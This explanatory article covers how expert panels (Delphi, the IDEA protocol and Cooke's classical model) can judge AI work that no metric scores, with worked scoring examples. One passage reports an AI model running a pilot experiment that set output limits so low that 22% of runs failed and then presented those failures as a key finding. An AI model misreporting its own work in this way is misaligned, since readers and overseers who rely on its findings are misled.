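# How expert panels can judge AI work when there is no metric

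## When an expert panel stands in for a metric

Structured expert elicitation is the practice of collecting and combining expert judgements by a procedure fixed in advance. Organisations use it when no measurement can answer their question, or none can do so in time. Health authorities use it to assess new treatments with limited trial data, and it is now one way to judge the quality of AI work. The procedure specifies who the experts are, what questions they answer, how much they see of each other's answers and how the organisers combine the judgements. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call a method structured only if its organisers prepare the protocol beforehand. They also limit the term to eliciting uncertain quantities, which experts express as probability distributions.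 Judging AI work requires a broader definition that includes opinions about quality.

The methods come from separate fields. In the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed Delphi, in which experts judge privately, see anonymous feedback from the group, and revise. In one early exercise they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. In the 1970s nuclear engineers used expert estimates to fill gaps in their failure data, because the accidents they most wanted to predict had hardly ever happened. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft who worked on risk, later devised the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Researchers in educational measurement contributed the ideas of reliability and validity. They also adopted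 pairwise comparison, in which judges choose the better of two pieces of work, from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to build a scale from such choices.

Supporters of different methods mostly disagree about what goes wrong when experts judge. Delphi's supporters think each expert knows something the others do not, so a panel does best when its members see one another's anonymous answers and reconsider their own. Supporters of the classical model think experts differ widely in how well they judge, whatever their reputations, so organisers should test them and give more weight to those who do well. Supporters of pairwise comparison think people are poor at putting numbers on quality and much better at saying which of two things is better, so organisers should ask only for comparisons.

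### Why some AI work has no score

A metric works when someone can specify in advance what a right answer looks like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, traces the limits of AI benchmarks to this requirement. Developers want to run benchmarks automatically, quickly and often, which restricts them to clean, closed tasks. Writing an article is not a closed task, because a hundred good articles could report the same survey with hardly a sentence in common, and no answer key could cover them all.

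Quality also has several parts. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training and testing, reviewed hundreds of failed submissions from AI agents on real freelance projects. In 45.6% of them the work fell below the standard a client would accept, 35.7% included incomplete or malformed files, and 17.6% had technical faults. A script can detect an empty folder or a truncated video, but it takes somebody who knows the trade to spot work that a client would send back. Two people can also weigh the parts of quality differently, and so rank the same pieces differently without either having made a mistake.

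Other work has faults that appear only later, when someone relies on it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by the model GPT-6 Astra. The model set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the systems under test. A reader who trusted the finding might have built a larger study on it. Faults in code can take longer to appear, since much of what makes code good or bad shows only when somebody has to change it.

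Asking more people does not help if they lack the background to judge the work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowd workers label images well but cannot reliably tell whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or health advice is clinically appropriate. These judgments therefore require experts, and we still have to work out what to ask them.

### Fact, quality and decision

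Suppose that a small firm has four AI systems build the same accounting program. The program must record invoices, match them to bank payments and produce a quarterly tax report. The firm has a set of automatic tests, and all four versions, A, B, C and D, pass every one. By that metric they are equal. The firm doubts that they are, with reason, since maintainers of real software often reject AI-written code that passes its tests. It hires six software engineers to judge the versions, and it could put three different questions to them about each:

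- **Fact:** how many working hours will an engineer who is new to the code need to extend the program to invoices in a second currency?
- **Quality:** how well built is it?
- **Decision:** would you accept it for use as it stands?

The question about hours has a true answer that nobody yet knows, but the firm could find it by paying an engineer to do the work and counting the hours. The firm can therefore test its experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. It can take these from earlier programming jobs with logged hours. If each engineer gives a range as well as a best guess, the firm can also check calibration, which is how well an expert's stated uncertainty matches how often the truth falls within the expert's ranges. The classical model depends on this kind of evidence. Averaging the estimates also makes sense, because an hour is the same length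 for all six engineers.

Some questions of fact have true answers that no one can observe. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies risk estimates from panels of AI models, gives the example of the probability that someone finds a novel way to break into a system. The paper tests the estimator indirectly, by checking whether its estimates are accurate on similar questions with known answers and whether they move in the right direction when relevant evidence comes in. It counts agreement with a panel of human experts only as supporting evidence, because experts are fallible. The first check depends heavily on how similar the questions are. An engineer whose estimates were accurate for billing software written by people might be badly off on code written by AI.

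No later measurement will show whether a judgement of quality was right. "Well built" covers readable code, sensible structure, careful error handling and more, and the engineers have no common unit for it, so two who hold the same opinion may give scores of 7 and 5 out of 10. Seed questions are also harder to use, because the only known answers are other experts' verdicts, and weighting the engineers by accuracy then means weighting them by how far they agree with those experts. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of units, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can both say that A is better built than B. The panel can still use Delphi, since experts can exchange reasons about anything, but if their scores converge, no outside fact can show whether they moved towards the truth.

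Deciding whether to accept a piece of work also requires a standard and a judgment about the consequences of falling short of it. Hong and her co-authors graded AI models on Epoch's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using a rubric (a written list of criteria) based on what Epoch expects of its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Hong and her co-authors report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a human had submitted it. Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard. Work that scores 65% could need an hour of polishing or have one fatal flaw, and whoever decides whether to accept it needs to know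 which.

Work can improve without changing the decision about whether to use it. In the earlier Epoch AI essay, the author gave a model two rounds of feedback on an article, around forty comments in total. The draft gained graphs and links and was readable by the end, but he still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. He judged the draft by whether he would use it, which is a sensible test but reflects only one person's judgment.

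Comparing the four versions therefore cannot tell the accounting firm whether to use any of them, because the best one may still be unfit. Panelists who agree on quality may also disagree on the decision. Two engineers could list the same defects in version B but vote differently because only one of them expects to maintain it. Before the panel votes, the firm has to say what accepting a version commits it to and how many votes acceptance requires.

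### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated judgements, or different judges, agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality the organisers want to measure. A panel can be very reliable but have very little validity.

Say the six engineers read version C and score it 8, 8, 9, 8, 8 and 8 out of 10 for how well built it is. They particularly like the short, clear code for correcting mistakes, which lets a clerk open an incorrect entry, type the right figure and save it. But this erases the old figure. Accountants correct an entry by adding a second one and keeping the original, so that an auditor can follow what happened. If "well built" means fit to keep a firm's accounts, all six engineers are wrong, because they were all trained in software and don't know bookkeeping. Ten more engineers would make the average more stable but no more accurate. Adding an accountant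 would probably make the panel agree less but judge the code better.

AI judges, models that grade the work of other models or of people, can fail in the same way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* points out that two language models may agree that a response is "balanced" when a specialist would disagree with both. But the paper's own standard is expert consensus, which can also miss something, as version C shows.

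Unreliable ratings can also leave a panel unable to show which system is better, as happened in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026). Experts rated research plans that AI agents wrote for a lung-cancer task, to see whether agents with added skills did better than the same models without them. The difference between the two groups was smaller than the average gap between experts rating the same plan. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the plans, was negative. The paper's possible explanations include a poor rating form, too little training for the raters, and real ambiguity about what makes a plan good. The plans may also have hardly differed in quality, in which case even careful raters would look unreliable, because there would be few real differences for them to agree on.

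### The OECD's panels on AI capabilities

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used expert panels to assess AI well before the current generation of models. In a chapter on the project's methods, Baret, Révai and colleagues explain that existing benchmarks were narrow, scattered and of little use to policy makers. The OECD therefore asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy and numeracy for people aged 16 to 65. The 2016 pilot used a two-day meeting, and the 2021 follow-up used a modified Delphi method.

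The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes a panel of eleven experts who had two weeks to rate privately whether AI could answer each of 113 test questions. They used a scale from 0% (a confident no) to 100% (a confident yes), in steps of 25 points, and were told to imagine a team with one year and $1 million to adapt current techniques to the test. Before a four-hour online discussion, each expert received a sheet with their own ratings beside the group average. They could revise their ratings in the survey afterwards, but none did. According to Baret and colleagues, experts often said in the meetings how they would change their ratings, but the final ratings did not include these changes.

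The panel agreed fairly well on literacy. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two-thirds of those who gave a definite yes or no agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. Numeracy went badly enough that the organisers brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning, and even then the experts reached two-thirds agreement on only 18 of 56 questions. Five of the fifteen experts gave average ratings between 0 and 20% and four between 80 and 100%, so an overall mean would have fallen between the two groups and hidden the split.

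Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the task. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the travel expenses due on the last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Experts who rated AI highly on this question imagined a system trained on many similar tables, while those who gave low ratings imagined a single system that could handle every question in the test. Both groups could have been right about the AI of 2021, because they were answering different questions. The four specialists had clearer instructions but still disagreed about whether the imagined year of preparation included the progress they expected from the field. In discussion, all four agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would.

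Nobody was going to spend the million dollars and build the system, so the OECD's seemingly factual question was never answered. The rating scale also mixed what AI could do with how sure the expert was. The ratings were also not always a valid measure of numeracy. Experts gave AI their lowest rating on an item that asks for a count of packaged bottles in a picture, because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine, even though the arithmetic was easy for it. That rating was misleading as a measure of numeracy, however well founded the experts' doubts about image recognition were.

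Panels were also expensive. For a larger trial with a school science test, the OECD approached about 170 experienced computer scientists and offered some of them €800, but only 18 completed the survey. Baret and colleagues conclude that the experts did not agree well enough on numbers, even where they agreed in words. The OECD shifted towards benchmarks and competitions, which its experts had already been citing to justify their ratings.

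The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales of AI ability, each with five levels. A core group of 30 experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. Expert judgement helps rate AI only where no formal test exists, as with social interaction and creativity. The ratings date from November 2024, which is old for AI, and the OECD planned a monthly expert survey to cover what public benchmarks miss. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project has already matched the scales to the requirements of occupations to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI.

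## Delphi panels: judge privately, read anonymous feedback, revise

Suppose the six engineers have each spent a day with version B of the accounting program. One has read the database code and another has tried to break the invoice form. A third has noticed that the program matches bank payments to invoices by amount alone, so if two customers each owe $500, it can credit the wrong one. If the firm averages their private scores at this point, that fault lowers one score out of six. The other five might have marked the program down too if they had known about it.

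Supporters of Delphi start from the problem that an average of first opinions gives too little weight to anything only one expert has seen. A meeting would let everyone hear about the payments, but the engineers would also learn who was most senior and who was prepared to argue longest. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, expect anonymity to reduce groupthink, pressure to conform and the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person colours how others take what that person says. Anonymity also lets people change their answers without losing face. An engineer who gave version B 90 out of 100 can quietly lower the score to 75 if nobody knows who gave the 90.

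Anonymity also hides who is likely to be right. If an accountant on the panel writes that a ledger must keep its old figures, the engineers cannot see that the comment came from the one person who would know, so they can judge it only by its written reason. Feedback also cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has, such as the bookkeeping the engineers lacked when they judged version C.

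### From the choice of panel to the revised answer

The choice of panel matters a great deal because the method depends on experts knowing different things. Khodyakov and his co-authors advise organisers to decide which kinds of expertise they need before inviting anyone, and to keep the research team off the panel. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's creators, was wary of "extreme specialists" and preferred people with broad expertise. Following that advice, the accounting firm should have looked for at least one engineer who had worked on financial software.

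Panels are usually small. A version of Delphi common in medicine takes 9 to 18 people. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) review 287 studies and warn that unequal numbers from different professions can tilt the result towards the largest group. Organisers also need to recruit extra members, because panels often lose at least half their experts before the last round. A large recent panel kept more of its members. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three months, and 79% completed all three rounds.

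Some organisers begin with an open round, in which the experts suggest what the panel should judge. Others begin by sending the experts a summary of the existing evidence. The experts then answer a fixed set of questions privately and explain their answers. The accounting firm asks each engineer to score how well built each version is from 0 to 100 and explain the score in a few sentences. It should also vary the order in which the engineers read the versions, because question order can affect answers and an engineer who has just read a very good version A may judge B harshly.

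The organisers now send every expert a summary of the group's answers, usually with the expert's own answer beside it. The summary gives a middle value, often the median, and a measure of spread, such as the range containing the middle half of the answers. It should also give the experts' reasons, without names. Saeri and his co-authors sent their panel histograms of the ratings, along with the experts' comments in full and in summary.

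The form of the feedback can affect how experts revise their answers. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group when they saw that agreement was above 75% than when it was lower. In another, experts changed their answers less often if the feedback reminded them of their earlier answers. Some practitioners therefore prefer to send reasons without numbers, so that nobody sides with the majority too early.

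Anonymous feedback only helps if the summary includes the experts' reasons. If an organiser reduces the engineer's report on version B to "some concerns about payment matching", the other five experts won't learn about the two customers who each owe $500. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a summary left out reasons like these, because 62% of the studies in the review did not report how they had analysed the experts' free-text answers.

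Finally, the experts answer the same questions again, still privately. They may keep their first answers, as everyone on the OECD's panel did. Most Delphi studies stop after two or three rounds, and a round can take one to eight weeks.

### Six scores for version B

The engineers' scores for version B change as follows between the two rounds:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40, 55, 60, 62, 70, 90 | 52, 58, 60, 62, 68, 75 |
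| Median | 61 | 61 |
| Highest minus lowest | 50 | 23 |
| Standard deviation | 16.6 | 8.0 |

Four engineers changed their estimates, all towards the median, and the spread fell by about half. The median did not change, so if the firm wanted only a single figure, the first round would have been enough.

Suppose the engineer who found the payment fault gave the 40. If the others had thought the fault was serious, most of their scores, and so the median, should have dropped. The 90 fell to 75, perhaps for that reason, but the engineer who found the fault went up by 12 points. Maybe somebody pointed out that the fix would take an afternoon, or the engineer saw a median of 61 and felt out of line. The scores would look the same either way, so the closer agreement is no evidence that the panel has become more accurate. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*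 notes that critics of Delphi also point to studies in which later rounds did no better than the first.

The written reasons may be more useful to the firm than the second set of scores, because it can test some of them. For example, it can enter two invoices for $500 and see where the payment goes, but it has no way to measure whether version B deserves a score of 61.

### When to stop, and what counts as consensus

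Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when answers stop changing, or when the panel reaches consensus. Answers can stop changing without consensus if the panel is split into two firm camps. Khodyakov and his co-authors want organisers to choose their stopping rule before they start.

Continuing until everyone agrees is risky, because people get tired and some will move towards the majority just to finish. Others leave, which can bring the scores closer together even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the engineers who gave version B 40 and 90 drop out after the first round, and the other four keep their scores of 55, 60, 62 and 70. The median is still 61, but every score is now within ten points of it.

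There is no standard definition of consensus either. Four-fifths of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed used percentage agreement, which requires a given share of the panel to choose the same answer or fall within the same range. Soares and colleagues report required shares from 51% to 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which maps earlier reviews of the method, cites one that found cut-offs from 20% to 100% and another that counted eleven statistical definitions.

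With this much choice, an organiser who has already seen the answers can usually find a rule that produces the desired result. All four rules below are reasonable, and they apply to the same six second-round scores for version B:

| Rule for consensus | Scores that meet it | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% within 10 points of the median | 5 of 6 (83%) | Yes |
| At least 75% within 5 points of the median | 3 of 6 (50%) | No |
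| At least 60% at 60 or above | 4 of 6 (67%) | Yes |
| At least 75% at 60 or above | 4 of 6 (67%) | No |

If the threshold for consensus is chosen after the scores are in, a manager who likes version B can report that the panel agreed it was good, and one who dislikes it can report that the panel failed to agree, both without misstating the scores. Meeting a threshold is informative only if the panel could have missed it, which is impossible when the threshold is set just below the result. So Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, want researchers to register their analysis plans in advance. Without a registered plan, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried several definitions of consensus and kept the one they liked. In one of the reviews that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* covers, 89% of studies had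 defined consensus beforehand, but in three others fewer than half had.

On a panel of six, agreement can be 67% or 83% but nothing in between, so consensus cut-offs of 70%, 75% and 80% all require five engineers to agree. The exact percentage matters much less than how far apart two scores can be and still count as agreement. The length of the scale also matters. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison of three scales, all with a 75% cut-off, in which the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the definitions counted different numbers of points as agreement.

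Saeri and his co-authors used a stricter rule for their five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to fall exactly on it. The first condition alone would be too weak, because a panel that split 30%, 40% and 30% between ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would pass. They set no threshold for the severity of the risks. Each expert had spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and forcing those answers into one category would have hidden the expert's uncertainty.

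Before the first round, the accounting firm could write down that it will accept a version only if at least five of the six engineers score it 60 or higher after the second round. Version B would then fail by one vote. If the firm publishes its study, it should include the rule. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a reporting guideline developed by a Delphi panel, recommends reporting both the definition of consensus and the criterion for stopping.

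### The IDEA protocol

Some organisers prefer not to seek consensus. Soares and her co-authors warn that methods which aim for it can make experts look more certain than they are by shrinking the differences between them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) used it with 76 participants in eight groups, who answered 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would strand.

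As in ordinary Delphi, participants first investigate each question and give private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to find out whether they understood the question the same way and what evidence they are relying on. Afterwards, each participant privately makes a second and final estimate. The organisers combine these final estimates mathematically, often with a simple average, so the group can produce an answer without everyone agreeing.

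Discussion lets experts ask each other what they meant, which is awkward through rounds of written feedback. It also reduces anonymity somewhat, since people on a video call can see who is speaking. The private final estimate offers some protection, because an engineer who agrees with a senior colleague during the call can still write down a different number.

IDEA also asks for more than a single figure. For a quantity, it uses four questions. If the firm wants to know how many hours a new engineer would need to add a second currency to version B, it asks each panellist:

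1. What is the lowest the number of hours could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The confidence question comes last because people are bad at producing a range to fit a set confidence level. If the firm asked for a range that was 90% certain to contain the answer, most engineers would make it too narrow. The four-step format lets them choose the range and then say how confident they are that it contains the answer. Hemming and her co-authors chose this format because earlier research had found that it reduces overconfidence.

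Suppose one engineer gives a range of 24 to 60 hours, a best estimate of 36 hours and 60% confidence in the range. Another may have given a range with 80% confidence, so the firm can't average the two directly. A common solution is to rescale every range to the same confidence level. To get from 60% to 80%, the firm multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 36 − 12 × 80/60 = 20 hours and the upper end 36 + 24 × 80/60 = 68 hours. This rule is rough, since a range's width need not grow in proportion to confidence, but it makes the ranges comparable. The firm can then average the six best estimates, the six lower ends and the six upper ends.

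To estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, panellists need to give only a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes groups that used this format to judge whether published social science findings would hold up in a repeat of the study. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes a similar process for journal reviewing, which would extend the protocol from questions of fact to judgements of quality. Reviewers could follow the same steps fairly easily, but the evidence for those steps applies less well to reviewing, because a repeated study can show that a forecast was wrong, and there is no equally definite test of a reviewer's opinion that a paper is good.

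### From benchmark scores to probabilities

IDEA has had a small trial on a question about AI that no benchmark answers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied how well a language model's results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, indicate what criminals could do with the model. In their scenario, a gang has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and must now develop and install malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the gang's chance of success at 25% without a language model. The experts estimated the chance with one, supposing that a particular Cybench challenge was the hardest the model could solve.

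They did this for five challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. The workshop lasted two hours. For each challenge, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. They gave single percentages, without IDEA's ranges.

They thought the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would raise the gang's chances from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise them to 40–65%.

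Those numbers come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question. The organisers then removed the answers of two who had misread the question, which conversations after the workshop confirmed, so the published estimates for the three hardest challenges come from five people. Removing answers after seeing them raises the same concern as choosing a threshold late, although the organisers had a reason besides the numbers. A pilot test might have caught the misreading earlier. Other experts were unsure whether the model could solve a challenge every time or only once, and how well the company defended itself.

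The organisers had split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were tidy puzzles and that real malware development is messier. On the hardest challenge, the three remaining members of group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. The average is 58%, which is far from every expert's estimate.

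In the raw estimates for the fourth challenge, agreement within each group increased after discussion, and the groups moved further apart. Group A's average rose from 52% to 58%, while group B's stayed at about 33%. The samples are tiny, and even the estimates made before discussion were not independent by then, since one expert in group B wrote that earlier discussion had changed which features of the last challenge to look at. Still, if the organisers had run only one group, they could have reported a panel in near agreement, at 38% or about 72% depending on the group. The obvious next step was to let each group read the other's reasons, but the two-hour workshop left no time for that.

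Discussion did seem to help with a simpler problem by clearing up a misunderstanding. One expert gave 75% for the easiest challenge and cut this to 30% after talking to the others. The order of the challenges probably distorted some estimates, because they ran from easiest to hardest and some experts felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. In a later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and a larger group kept IDEA but asked for a most likely value with a range around it. They also explored using language models as additional estimators.

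### Finding out what quality consists of

An open question in the first round can help when a panel doesn't yet know what to score. Valdivia and Burelli (2025), in *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, took 23 dimensions of story quality from earlier research, including coherence, surprise and character development. They asked ten people who design game stories or work with AI-written ones to rate the importance of each dimension from 1 to 5. Every dimension had a median of at least 3, and six had a median of 4.5 or more.

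The experts also used the Kano model from customer research to sort the dimensions by their likely effect on players. They classed correct grammar as a quality that players take for granted and notice only when it is missing. A surprising plot can delight players, but they won't complain if it isn't there. Importance and effect did not always match. For example, the absence of offensive content had a median importance of only 3, yet the experts classed it as something every story must have.

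The most useful result came from the experts' comments. They pointed out that the list covered neither distinctive narrative voice nor whether a story fits its genre, and Valdivia and Burelli added both dimensions. An AI system that writes a competent hard-boiled detective story has failed if the player asked for fantasy. A panel limited to the original 23 dimensions could have scored that story very consistently without being able to record the problem.

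Valdivia and Burelli report only the first round, before the experts had seen one another's answers or revised their own, so the study is so far a good expert survey. The published table gives medians without a measure of spread. A median of 4 could mean that all ten experts chose 4, or that they disagreed widely on either side of it. The experts also rated the importance of the dimensions without scoring any stories, so the study cannot show whether two designers who agree that voice matters would recognise it in the same story.

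## Weighting experts by their tested accuracy

A Delphi panel weights every member's answer equally. If three of the six engineers habitually underestimate how long a job takes, the group's median will probably be too low, and a round of feedback may pull the other three down towards it. Supporters of the classical model prefer to test every expert on seed questions first, to find out who underestimates, and then weight their answers accordingly.

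The main argument for weighting experts by their tested accuracy is that most do badly on the test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysed 33 panels that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. About 320 experts each answered between seven and seventeen seed questions from their own fields. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the other 233 results. More than half the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

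There is little sign that organisers can pick out the good experts by reputation instead of testing them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels whose members had rated one another's expertise. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. Weights based on scientific citations also did badly. On a panel about invasive species in the Great Lakes, all nine members had strong credentials, yet their scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one hundred-millionth.

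An expert can know the subject well and still get a low score. An engineer can write excellent code, for example, but be very bad at saying how uncertain an estimate is. But the accounting firm needs experts who can judge that uncertainty, because it wants to know how many hours to budget for.

### Percentiles and seed questions

Experts on these panels usually estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. They think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, an equal chance of being above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th. The range from the 5th to the 95th should therefore contain the truth nine times in ten. Unlike IDEA, the classical model fixes the confidence level in advance, since the seed questions will show whose ranges are too narrow.

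The firm's target question is again how many hours it would take to add a second currency to version B. Its seed questions could ask how many hours ten other jobs took, using jobs whose hours were logged. The engineers would see the code and the job description, but not the log.

The choice of jobs matters because the method assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the target. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions on the same subject whose answers will come out soon after the experts give their estimates, and turn to past results from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. So the firm's best seeds would be jobs on AI-written accounting programs due to finish next month, and its worst would be old jobs on other kinds of software written by people. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke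 report that experts do no better than anyone else on questions like the population of Venice, and that their scores on such questions do not predict how well they judge their own field.

### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the organisers actually observe s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is the relative entropy:

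D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, and D is zero if the shares match exactly. If a well-calibrated expert answers N independent questions, 2N × D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That is one fewer than the number of bins, because the shares must add up to 1. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed 2N × D.

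Suppose an engineer answers ten seeds and the true hours fall in the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then:

- D = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444
- 2N × D = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89
- Calibration score = 0.83

This is the highest score anyone can get with ten seeds, since a perfect match would need half a seed in each outer bin. If the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, D is 1.36, 2N × D is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005. That engineer's ranges should have missed the truth on about one of the ten questions, but they missed it on eight.

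The score gives no credit for a median close to the truth. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges for ten seeds. One gets four medians exactly right but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The first expert scores lower because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, which gives that expert counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1. A gap of that size between two experts therefore means very little, although the gap between 0.83 and 0.000005 means a great deal.

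### The information score and the weights

An engineer could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving ranges so wide that they rule almost nothing out. The classical model therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's answers are. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles, and the true answer if they know it. They usually extend it by 10% of its length at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins cover, the information score for the question is:

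I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Suppose the engineers' percentiles for version B run from 20 to 120 hours. The extended interval then runs from 10 to 130, a width of 120 hours. An engineer who answers 30, 50 and 80 divides it into bins of 20, 20, 30 and 50 hours, which gives an information score of 0.55. One who answers 28, 30 and 32 scores 2.8. The organisers average these scores over the seed questions to get each expert's overall information score.

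The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get a weight of zero. The organisers then divide each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1. With a cut-off of 0.05, the firm's panel might look like this:

| Engineer | Seeds in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
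| 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 7% |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.014 | 1.2 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0.0003 | 1.5 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.1 | 0.00001 | 0 |

Engineer 3's ranges contained all ten answers, but they were too wide to be informative. Engineer 5 was too optimistic, and half the jobs took longer than this engineer's 95th percentile. Engineer 6 gave the narrowest ranges and had the worst calibration. Narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

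### Pooling the answers

The organisers now turn each expert's percentiles into a full probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of these densities:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₆f₆(x)

For version B, in hours, the result is:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
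| Engineer 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Engineer 3 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Engineer 4 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Engineer 5 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Engineer 6 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Pool, equal weights | 21 | 38 | 102 |
| Pool, performance weights | 29 | 55 | 100 |

The weights raise the median from 38 hours to 55 because the three engineers who failed the test were also the three most optimistic about this job. Weighting can change the median less on a real panel. On the Great Lakes panel, two of the nine experts got all the weight, but the medians stayed close to those from equal weights. The main difference was that equal weights gave 90% ranges that were on average 34% wider.

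Pooling distributions differs from averaging the experts' percentiles, a common way to combine ranges in IDEA. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. A pooled distribution keeps both original ranges possible. Colson and Cooke report that, in the 33 panels, averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 cases, while the lowest score for an equally weighted pool of distributions was 0.04. A group that uses IDEA could pool its experts' distributions with equal weights, which requires no seed questions.

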